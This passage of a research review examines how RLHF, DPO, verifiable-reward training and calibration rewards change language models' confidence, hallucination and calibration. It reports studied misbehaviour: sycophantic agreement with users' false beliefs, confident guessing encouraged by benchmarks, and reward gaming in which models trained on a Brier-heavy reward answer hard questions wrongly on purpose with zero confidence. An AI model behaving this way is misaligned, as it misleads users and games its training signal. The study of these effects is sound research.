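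The choice of models limits what one can infer about preference tuning in general. Xiao and colleagues picked models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its calibration was decent. They also say Vicuna was trained with RLHF, but Mukobi and colleagues list it among models made by supervised fine-tuning alone.

Training on correct letters restored calibration here, while the same kind of training made Llama overconfident on the duplicate-question task, probably because the questions differed in difficulty. This training heavily penalises confident wrong answers, so a model that starts out overconfident and gets more than a third of its training questions wrong will become less confident, while a model that masters an easy task will become more confident. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised training also repaired the calibration of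 Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, giving an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 on seven benchmarks.

The constant temperature of 2.5 that had worked for Anthropic's models was less reliable for Llama 2 Chat 70B. When He and colleagues applied it, the ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.077 on professional law questions but rose from 0.051 to 0.146 on high school government and politics questions. The model was already well calibrated on the politics questions, and the correction made it underconfident.

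### Asking the model how sure it is

If token probabilities after tuning reflect a choice of what to say, asking a model how confident it is might work better than reading those probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tried this in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), mainly with closed commercial models. According to summaries by He and colleagues and by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the confidence that tuned models stated in their replies was better calibrated than their token probabilities. So at least some information about which answers are likely to be right survived tuning and could affect what the models said.

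Stated confidence is not always better calibrated than token probabilities. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuned models in the chat format had an ECE of 0.41 to 0.71 when they stated their confidence as a percentage, much worse than with token probabilities. The comparison puts stated confidence at a disadvantage, because the researchers asked about each question's four options in turn, so three quarters of the options were wrong. A model that always replied "100%" would have an ECE of 0.75, and Gemma 3 4B had 0.71. The base models also did badly, with ECEs of 0.17 to 0.52, but each did better than its tuned version.

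Part of the problem is that tuned models are more confident in answers presented as their own. The effect was larger for stated confidence than for P(True). It was 18 percentage points when models gave a percentage and 27 when they chose words on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Moving the same answer into the user's message lowered the ECE by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose this as a remedy that requires no retraining.

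These models were less confident in an answer when it came from the user, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a model that flattered its users. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the approval hypothesis, because the user's message contained the answer without insisting on it, and raters may well prefer assistants that stand by what they have said.

### What laboratories publish

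Publishing calibration results did not become standard practice after OpenAI's two plots. The 2026 review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, which found no calibration results for nine recent releases, also covered DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The developers of all nine models published results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. A program can mark answers right or wrong on most of those benchmarks, so measuring calibration would require little more than recording a confidence for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want leaderboards to add a calibration column and reviewers to treat missing calibration results as a gap in the method.

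The newest releases in the review are from the first half of 2026, so later system cards could contain exceptions. Outsiders can repeat the comparison that OpenAI published for GPT-4 on open models, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did for three of the families in the review. Only the developers can repeat it for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because no one else has the base models.

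## Apple's 2025 study of why base models are calibrated

The experiments on GPT-4 and the open models showed that base models were calibrated but not why. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next token and never compares its confidence with how often it is right. Nakkiran and colleagues, at Apple, proposed an explanation in November 2025 and tested it on questions that models answer in their own words. If they are right, base models are calibrated to their training text, so their calibration is evidence of truth-tracking only to the extent that the text is reliable.

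### Fifty answers to one question

The study measures semantic confidence. For each question, the researchers wrote a prompt with five worked examples and sampled 50 replies at temperature 1. They reduced each reply to its core answer, using simple text matching for bare numbers and a second language model, Qwen3-14B, for full sentences. For example, Qwen3-14B turned "Natalia sold 72 clips in April and May combined" into 72. On trivia questions, it also judged whether two answers meant the same thing, as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" do.

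The largest group of replies counts as the model's answer, and that group's share of the 50 replies is the model's confidence. The researchers compared confidence with accuracy on up to 10,000 questions per dataset, using a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

### An easy way to lower the loss

Suppose a base model answers many questions with 70% semantic confidence but is right on only 60% of them. Pretraining minimises a loss, which for each text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A simple correction would lower this model's loss. Whenever the semantic confidence is 70%, multiply the probability of every reply in the largest group by 9/14, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The largest group then gets 60% and the other replies 40%.

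On the 60% of questions where the largest group was right, the correct answer becomes less probable and the loss rises by 0.154. On the other 40%, the correct answer becomes more probable and the loss falls by 0.288. The average loss falls by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154, or about 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, so a base model should not be miscalibrated in this way.

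Their main theorem makes the connection between calibration and loss exact. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to the reference answer y to question x. A correction τ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. It multiplies the probability of each reply in the largest group by e^τ, using the value of τ for the model's confidence on that question, and then rescales. In the example, τ is about −0.44 at 70% confidence. Writing p_τ for the corrected model, the theorem states that the original model is perfectly calibrated if and only if, for every τ,

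average of −log p(y | x) ≤ average of −log p_τ(y | x)

A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone would improve its predictions. This is because the slope of the loss, when a correction is first applied, equals confidence minus accuracy. The slope is 0.10 in the example, and it is zero at every level of confidence only if the model is calibrated.

The researchers also prove an approximate version, in which nearly calibrated models are those whose loss would barely fall with such corrections. Closing a gap of g between confidence and accuracy lowers the loss on the affected questions by at least 2g². The reduction is at least 0.02 for a gap of ten percentage points but may be as little as 0.0008 for a gap of two. Pretraining therefore provides little pressure to remove small errors, so calibration should be good but not perfect.

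The theorem applies to any model, however it was made. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to explain why real base models are calibrated, and they support these steps but do not fully prove them.

| Step in the explanation | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no correction that would be easy for the model to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker, related result |
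| The corrections are easy to learn if the model can foresee its own spread of answers | Proof that a small addition to the model could make them, but not that training would find it |

Foresight matters because a language model writes one token at a time. When asked for the capital of France, it can lower its overall probability of answering Paris only by changing the probabilities of its first token, before it has started writing "Paris" or "It's Paris". It can make the right change only if it already has an estimate of how likely it is to answer Paris. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but a model usually can't predict its final answer to a long maths problem before it has done the working.

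### Short answers and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer, with the last used only for maths questions.

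Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. By contrast, Anthropic's larger base models had been better calibrated than its smaller ones on questions with lettered options. Small models may have trouble with the lettered format itself, but the Apple study didn't test that.

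Many tuned models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately, but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. Tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

The underconfidence comes from counting the largest group as the answer. Suppose that on every question 30 of the 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer, while the other 20 make different mistakes. The largest group is always right, so accuracy is 100%, but confidence is 60%, which gives a calibration error of 0.40. A single chain would be right 60% of the time, so the spread of answers still accurately reflects the model's reliability. These base models had no preference tuning, so their miscalibration can't be a sign that they had learned to seek approval.

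To test whether foresight matters, the researchers trained small add-on networks for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. Each add-on saw only a GSM8K question and had to predict the distribution of final answers the model would give. This test needs no answer key, because it compares the add-on's predictions with the model's own answers, right or wrong. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated. Prediction and calibration were both poor for step-by-step reasoning, and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. These results support the explanation, though only on one dataset and one family of models.

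*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that the Apple study covers only short answers. An explanatory paragraph may contain several claims, some true and some false, so it is less clear what a single confidence level for the whole paragraph would mean.

### One Mistral model in three versions

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the base model Mistral 7B with two versions of it, one with supervised instruction tuning alone and one with supervised tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. This comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning much better than OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show the model only before and after all of post-training.

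The theory predicts something like this result. Supervised tuning keeps the prediction loss of pretraining, so the same argument for calibration applies. DPO replaces that loss, so the argument no longer gives a reason to expect calibration, though miscalibration isn't guaranteed either. The same is true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), even though its reward comes from an answer key rather than people's approval, because the argument depends on whether training uses a prediction loss.

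However, supervised tuning alone made Vicuna overconfident, and it usually worsened calibration in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is the choice of model. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on three sets of instructions. For two of these sets, OpenHermes and the Tülu 3 mixture, they report the ECE on a version of MMLU in 42 languages:

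| Model | Base | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tülu 3 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |

Supervised tuning barely worsened Mistral 7B's calibration, and slightly improved it on a harder multilingual test. If Nakkiran and colleagues had used Gemma 2 2B, supervised tuning might have looked much more harmful. Huang and colleagues prevented most of the damage with label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less certain targets. For Gemma 2 2B tuned on OpenHermes, smoothing reduced the ECE from 0.317 to 0.044 with almost no change in accuracy.

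How confidence is measured may also matter. The earlier studies used token probabilities, whereas semantic confidence depends on how much a model's answers agree. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined supervised tuning in 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. Calibration got worse in 112 and better in 104. After tuning, probability-based measures tended towards overconfidence and consistency-based measures towards underconfidence. Semantic confidence is a consistency-based measure, so it may miss overconfidence that token probabilities would show.

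Finally, supervised tuning can go on for too long. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that tuning a model on examples it already knows tends to make it overconfident, because its confidence keeps growing after its accuracy has levelled off. This is compatible with the Apple theory, which requires low loss on new questions, not just on the training examples. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same explanation for overconfident image classifiers, which developers often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise.

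All this makes the theory harder to test on supervised tuning, because good calibration supports it, while poor calibration can be explained by excessive training or by test questions unlike the training data. In November 2025, the study's summary attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", but the version for the ICLR conference in 2026 refers to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral comparison is good evidence that preference tuning can further harm calibration after supervised tuning, but weak evidence that supervised tuning is harmless.

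### Calibrated to the text

In the theorem, an answer is "right" if it matches the reference answer y. That reference is the answer key's entry in a quiz, but in pretraining it is whatever the writer wrote next, whether or not it is true. The argument therefore implies that pretraining calibrates a model to its training text.

Suppose that 80% of the texts that answer a question repeat a misconception and 20% give the truth. A model minimises its average loss, at 0.50, by giving the misconception a probability of 80%. If it gave the truth 80% instead, its average loss would be 1.33, so pretraining penalises the model for favouring the truth. In 50 sampled replies, the misconception would appear about 40 times. The model's semantic confidence in this false answer would therefore be 80%, which is also the probability that the next text answering the question will repeat it.

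A test of only such questions would show the problem, because the model would be 80% confident in each answer and always wrong, but an ordinary test might not show it. For example, a test might have 100 questions, on each of which 80% of texts agree on an answer, with the majority right on 80 questions and wrong on 20. The base model would give every majority answer 80% confidence and be right 80 times, so its ECE would be zero even though it repeated all 20 misconceptions.

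Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory strictly implies calibration only on the distribution of text the model was trained on. They assume that pretraining data are large and varied enough that a model behaves as if it had also been trained on quiz questions. They exclude TruthfulQA from this assumption because it is built around common misconceptions, so miscalibration there would be consistent with their theory.

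Anthropic's large base models were nevertheless well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options. This need not conflict with the idea that base models match how often answers appear in text, because the relevant text is text that resembles the prompt. A misconception may dominate casual conversation but be rare in exam papers with answer keys. A model that only predicts how documents continue could therefore give the true answer when the prompt looks like an exam.

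Base models may also do a little better than copying the proportions in their training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on text that solved the same maths problems both correctly and incorrectly. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, where copying the proportions would give 50%. Smaller models did not show this preference in the main experiment. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was five percentage points above the copying level when the errors were random, and seven below it when they followed a rule the model could learn. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but consistent ones, such as popular misconceptions, generally do not.

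### Why calibrated models produce falsehoods

A calibrated model can produce falsehoods even if its training text is perfectly accurate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule. Their example is a report that someone ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. They, too, define calibration by reference to text. A model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with about that frequency in naturally occurring text.

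If a model is trained on a million lunch reports, all true, and half of them appear only once, then about half of future reports will be new to the model. This follows from a statistical result, going back to Alan Turing, that the share of reports seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next report will be new. To be calibrated, the model must therefore give about half of its probability to unseen reports. Nothing in its training distinguishes the true unseen reports from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous because each person could have eaten many things but ate only one, so nearly all of that half goes to false reports.

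For a training set of n documents, the simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

With a million reports, the last term is 0.007. If false reports outnumber true ones by a large enough factor, at least 49% of the lunch reports a perfectly calibrated model generates must be false.

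The proof assumes an idealised setting in which each document contains at most one fact, there is no prompt, and no unseen claim is more likely to be true than another. It doesn't apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules, or to facts that the training text repeats. Most books and articles are mentioned many times, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references must have some other cause, such as a model's limited capacity.

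A model can avoid these falsehoods by giving up calibration. If it repeated only the lunch reports in its training text, it would never produce a false one. But it would assign no probability to the new reports that make up half of future text, so its miscalibration would be about 0.5. A model can therefore become more truthful while losing calibration. Kalai and Vempala suggest that GPT-4's plots fit this pattern. They also note that the plots measure calibration on multiple-choice answers, which differs from the kind in their theorem, so the suggestion is speculative.

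Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found the predicted trade-off between calibration and avoiding falsehoods in controlled simulations. The rate of falsehoods rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of falsehoods.

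*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". It compares generating statements with the simpler task of sorting valid statements from errors. The sorting task uses equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and a statement is classified as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, a calibrated model's error rate in generating is at least twice its error rate in sorting. If it sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

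Birthdays fit this analysis well because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also asked a tuned model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

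Each of those replies was definite and false, but together they show uncertainty. A base model with no information about a birthday could give every date a probability of 1/365 and be perfectly calibrated, even though nearly every date it produced would be false. Its semantic confidence would be low, as it should be, but 50 samples are too few to measure it precisely. At least two of 50 random dates almost always match, so the most common date would usually make up at least 4% of the samples instead of 0.3%.

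The lower bounds assume training text without errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher, partly because base models also copy mistakes from their training text. They cite evidence that post-training reduces some of these mistakes, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which calibration to the text would preserve.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can reduce falsehoods at the cost of calibration, but models still make confident guesses afterward. Kalai and colleagues argue that these guesses persist because of how developers evaluate their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

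Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing falsehoods. They therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would help while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. A version of the paper was published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

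Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, each wrong answer loses nine points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, so it should say that it doesn't know. If it is 95% sure, its expected score is 0.5, so it should answer. An experimenter could vary the threshold and check whether the model abstains when it should. That would test whether the model can use its information about its own errors, without asking it to state a probability.

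A model can be under pressure to guess even when no person judges its answers. A program can grade MMLU-Pro against an answer key and SWE-bench by running tests on the code, and both benchmarks score a lucky guess higher than an honest "I don't know". We would therefore expect a confident wrong birthday from a model developed to score well on correctness, as well as from one trained to please raters who like definite answers.

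## Three kinds of reward compared: approval, correctness and calibration

Researchers have trained language models on three kinds of reward: people's approval, correctness against an answer key, and how accurately the model states its confidence. Models became more confident under both of the first two. If overconfidence after tuning were a sign of approval-seeking, it should appear under the first and be absent, or much weaker, under the second. A short calculation explains why both rewards raise confidence.

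### How a reward sharpens a probability

RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and RLVR often does the same. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the responses the new model gives. For a given prompt, training therefore maximises

average of r(y) − β × average of log(p_new(y) / p_old(y))

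where r(y) is the reward for response y. Now define a third distribution,

p*(y) = p_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(p*(y) / p_old(y)) + β log Z, and putting this into the first expression turns it into

β log Z − β × average of log(p_new(y) / p*(y))

The first term does not depend on the new model. The second is β times a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best new model is therefore p*, in which each probability is proportional to the old one times e^(r/β). With two possible answers, Z cancels, so the new odds are the old odds times e^(reward gap/β).

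Suppose a type of question has two possible answers, and the starting model gives 70% probability to one that is right 70% of the time. If raters favour that answer by a reward gap of one β, tuning multiplies its odds of 7 to 3 by 2.72, which raises its probability to 86%. When β is small, a slight preference is enough to produce this gap. At β = 0.1, the usual formula for reward models gives a gap of one β when 52.5% of raters prefer the answer.

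If the reward is instead 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the more likely answer earns 0.7 on average and the other earns 0.3, because the model cannot distinguish the exceptions among questions of this type. With β = 0.1, this gap of 0.4 multiplies the more likely answer's odds by e^4, or about 55, which raises its probability to 99%.

| Reward | Probability of the likelier answer | Share of sampled answers that are right |
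|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70% | 58% |
| Raters favour the likelier answer by one β | 86% | 65% |
| Raters favour the other answer by one β | 46% | 48% |
| Correctness, with β = 0.1 | 99% | 70% |

The correctness reward produces the most overconfident model in the table, but that model is also right most often. When raters favour the answer that is usually wrong, a gap of one β makes the model less confident and changes its preferred answer. A gap of three β would give the usually wrong answer a probability of 90%. Misguided approval therefore does harm by changing which answer the model prefers, and the model's confidence in that answer may be high or low.

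The same calculation may help explain why a single temperature repaired the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models. Under a correctness reward with β = 0.1, answers that are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time end up with probabilities of about 92%, 99% and almost 100%. Applying a temperature of 5.7 to all three lowers them to 60%, 70% and 86%, close to the original calibration. The effect of an approval reward would be as easy to undo only if raters' preferences lined up with the model's original probabilities.

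### Reward models and stated confidence

Preference tuning could also affect the confidence a model states in its replies, if reward models score confident replies higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether they do on RewardBench, a set of response pairs that each contain a better "chosen" response and a worse "rejected" one. They made two copies of the same response and added a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher. When the rejected response stated high confidence and the chosen response stated low confidence, the models scored the rejected response higher much more often than they had when neither stated a confidence.

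The reward models favoured confidence even in rejected responses, which are the better test of bias because favouring confidence makes sense when a response is correct. It is less clear that this bias came from people, since preference datasets generally lack responses with explicit confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues note. The reward models were probably extrapolating from something else that raters liked.

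Models also stated higher confidence after preference tuning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, instruction-tuned models gave a range of confidence scores, while their RLHF and DPO versions gave mostly high ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) did not rise correspondingly. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF degrades calibration, but in their figures for Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after RLHF in nine of twelve comparisons.

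Results on the maths test GSM8K show how this can happen. With step-by-step reasoning, RLHF raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. If a model is overconfident at every level, its mean confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which here is about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. On that assumption, the model's stated confidence was almost total even before RLHF, and ECE fell because accuracy rose.

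Leng and colleagues then retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, tuning with this reward model gave a lower ECE than ordinary RLHF on all six datasets, including 0.121 compared with 0.173 on CommonsenseQA. AUROC rose on three datasets and fell on the other three, so the model did not become generally better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The method needs preference labels but no answer key. A reward based on approval can therefore improve calibration, so better calibration after tuning is not in itself evidence that a model has begun to track truth.

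### When approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a more specific failure than overconfidence, because the model has to favour what the user believes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the optimum derived above and work out when RLHF makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often. Let g(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For a single prompt, their first theorem states that

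rate of agreement after − rate before = covariance of g(y) and e^(r(y)/β), divided by Z

with the covariance taken over the starting model's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average e^(r/β) than correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time and every agreeing response earns one β more than every correction. The rate of agreement then rises to 40%. A model that never agreed to begin with would not change at all, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero.

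When β is large, training changes the model only a little, and average rewards determine which kind of response becomes more common. When β is small, a few responses with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose all corrections earn 0, while 90% of agreeing responses earn −1 and the other 10% earn 4. Agreeing responses earn −0.5 on average, so at β = 10 training makes agreement slightly less common. At β = 1, the responses that earn 4 outweigh the rest, and agreement becomes more common. Harder optimisation can therefore make a model sycophantic even when the reward model favours corrections on average.

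Shapira and colleagues trace the average rewards back to the raters' preferences. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they consider the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreement earns the higher average reward if and only if these log-odds are positive on average across all pairs. Correction can therefore earn the higher average reward even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, if 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, the average log-odds are negative.

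Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's false belief. They took factual questions with a false belief added, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. When the reward models scored these, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then sampled several responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more responses made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

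So on most of these prompts, a reward learned from preferences would have moved the model towards the truth. The theorem also shows that sycophancy and overconfidence have little to do with each other. Sycophancy increases only if the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, while a model becomes overconfident if the reward favours, for whatever reason, the answer to which the model already gives the highest probability.

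### Overconfidence from an answer key

RLVR tests this directly because its reward doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the response. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with a reward for correct final answers. The model's mean token confidence on problems from the difficult 2024 AIME competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

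Calibration improved by one measure and worsened by another. Averaged over five maths tests, accuracy rose from 49% to 60% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues also measured overconfidence alone, using only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their formula can't give a value larger than ECE, so they probably averaged over the answers in those bins instead of over all answers. AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, fell from 0.796 to 0.749.

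The released Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so some of its initial overconfidence could have come from preference tuning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoided this problem by starting from a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy with ordinary RLVR and another with their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which also rewards accurate confidence. For training, they used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then asked the base model and both trained copies to state their confidence on HotpotQA and on six tests not used in training.

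| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After RLVR, the model's accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on HotpotQA and almost exactly 100% on the other tests, and its AUROC is 0.50. A model that said it was certain of every answer would produce these figures. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, so calibration clearly got worse there. The model had no preference tuning at any stage. People wrote the answer key, but nobody judged the model's responses or how confident they sounded.

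The optimum derived earlier explains why RLVR inflates the probability of an answer, but it doesn't explain the model's stated certainty. Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model for its confidence only after training, so no reward had depended on its stated confidence. The base model's stated confidence already averaged about 93%, and training on correctness removed the little variation in it.

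### A reward for stating 70%

RLCR asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0, minus (q − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the expected reward is

0.7 − 0.7 × (1 − q)² − 0.3 × q²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.40 when the model states 100% confidence, 0.45 when it states 50%, and 0.49, the maximum, when it states 70%. In general, for an answer that is right with probability p and a stated confidence of q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence p, which gives p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

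The balance between the two terms matters because the Brier term alone gives no penalty to a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. An answer with an honest confidence of 70% receives an average penalty of 0.21. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with only the Brier term, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets.

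Another experiment doubled the weight of the Brier term and kept the reward for correctness. If p is the model's chance of answering correctly, its best expected reward is then p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns zero, so the model gains by answering hard questions wrongly. On a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy was 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% for a model trained on correctness alone. Some models replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same reward did no visible damage on one of the two maths datasets but reduced accuracy to almost nothing on the other.

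RLCR strikes the right balance between correctness and calibration. Damani and colleagues found that, compared with RLVR, it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03. On maths problems, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the researchers gave the RLVR model the same instruction, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without it.

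The improvement carried over only partly to other tests, where RLCR's ECE was 0.21. Damani and colleagues also compared the confidence the model gave to different answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, these confidences should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were mostly close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, so the model could be confident in several contradictory answers.

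### Problems that calibration rewards leave

Ma and colleagues later found that RLCR reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems to 33%, compared with 40% for a model trained on correctness alone and asked for its confidence in the same way. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the change that would most improve its accuracy partly conflicts with the one that would most improve its calibration. Their alternative rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, applying each reward only to the relevant tokens. This raised accuracy to 42%, with a slightly lower ECE than RLCR.

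Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a different weakness. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states, and before training, fewer than 5% of responses from Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 50%. RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The model still stated only a few high values, which training shifted to match its average accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Ma and colleagues, however, report a higher AUROC after RLCR for the same model, so the weakness may depend on the details of training.

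Wang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead uses the confidence the model states both during its reasoning and alongside its answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence before and after it reasons. The first figure should match how often the model solves the problem, and the second whether this particular answer is right, much like P(IK) and P(True) in Anthropic's study. Rewarding each figure against its own target cut a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on a maths test by about half, compared with the best method in which the model is asked only once.

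In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) sampled repeated answers from a Llama model trained with RLCR and found that its stated confidence varied widely between answers with the same meaning. They conclude that such methods calibrate "a reporting interface" and not the model's underlying uncertainty. Their own method instead rewards right answers for agreeing with the other answers sampled for the same question, and wrong answers for disagreeing, so that agreement becomes a sign of correctness and the model doesn't have to state a confidence.

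Across four question-answering datasets, this gave the Llama model a mean ECE of 0.108 and an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.163 and 0.702 for RLCR's stated confidence. In the same experiments, RLVR changed the mean ECE of three models by less than 0.015 when confidence was measured by agreement between sampled answers, so a correctness reward does not damage every kind of confidence equally.

### Policies and beliefs

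Readers of OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 pointed out that a model's answer probabilities after reinforcement learning reflect a policy for choosing answers and don't necessarily express belief. The best policy may be to give an answer 99% probability even when the model's information supports only 70%.

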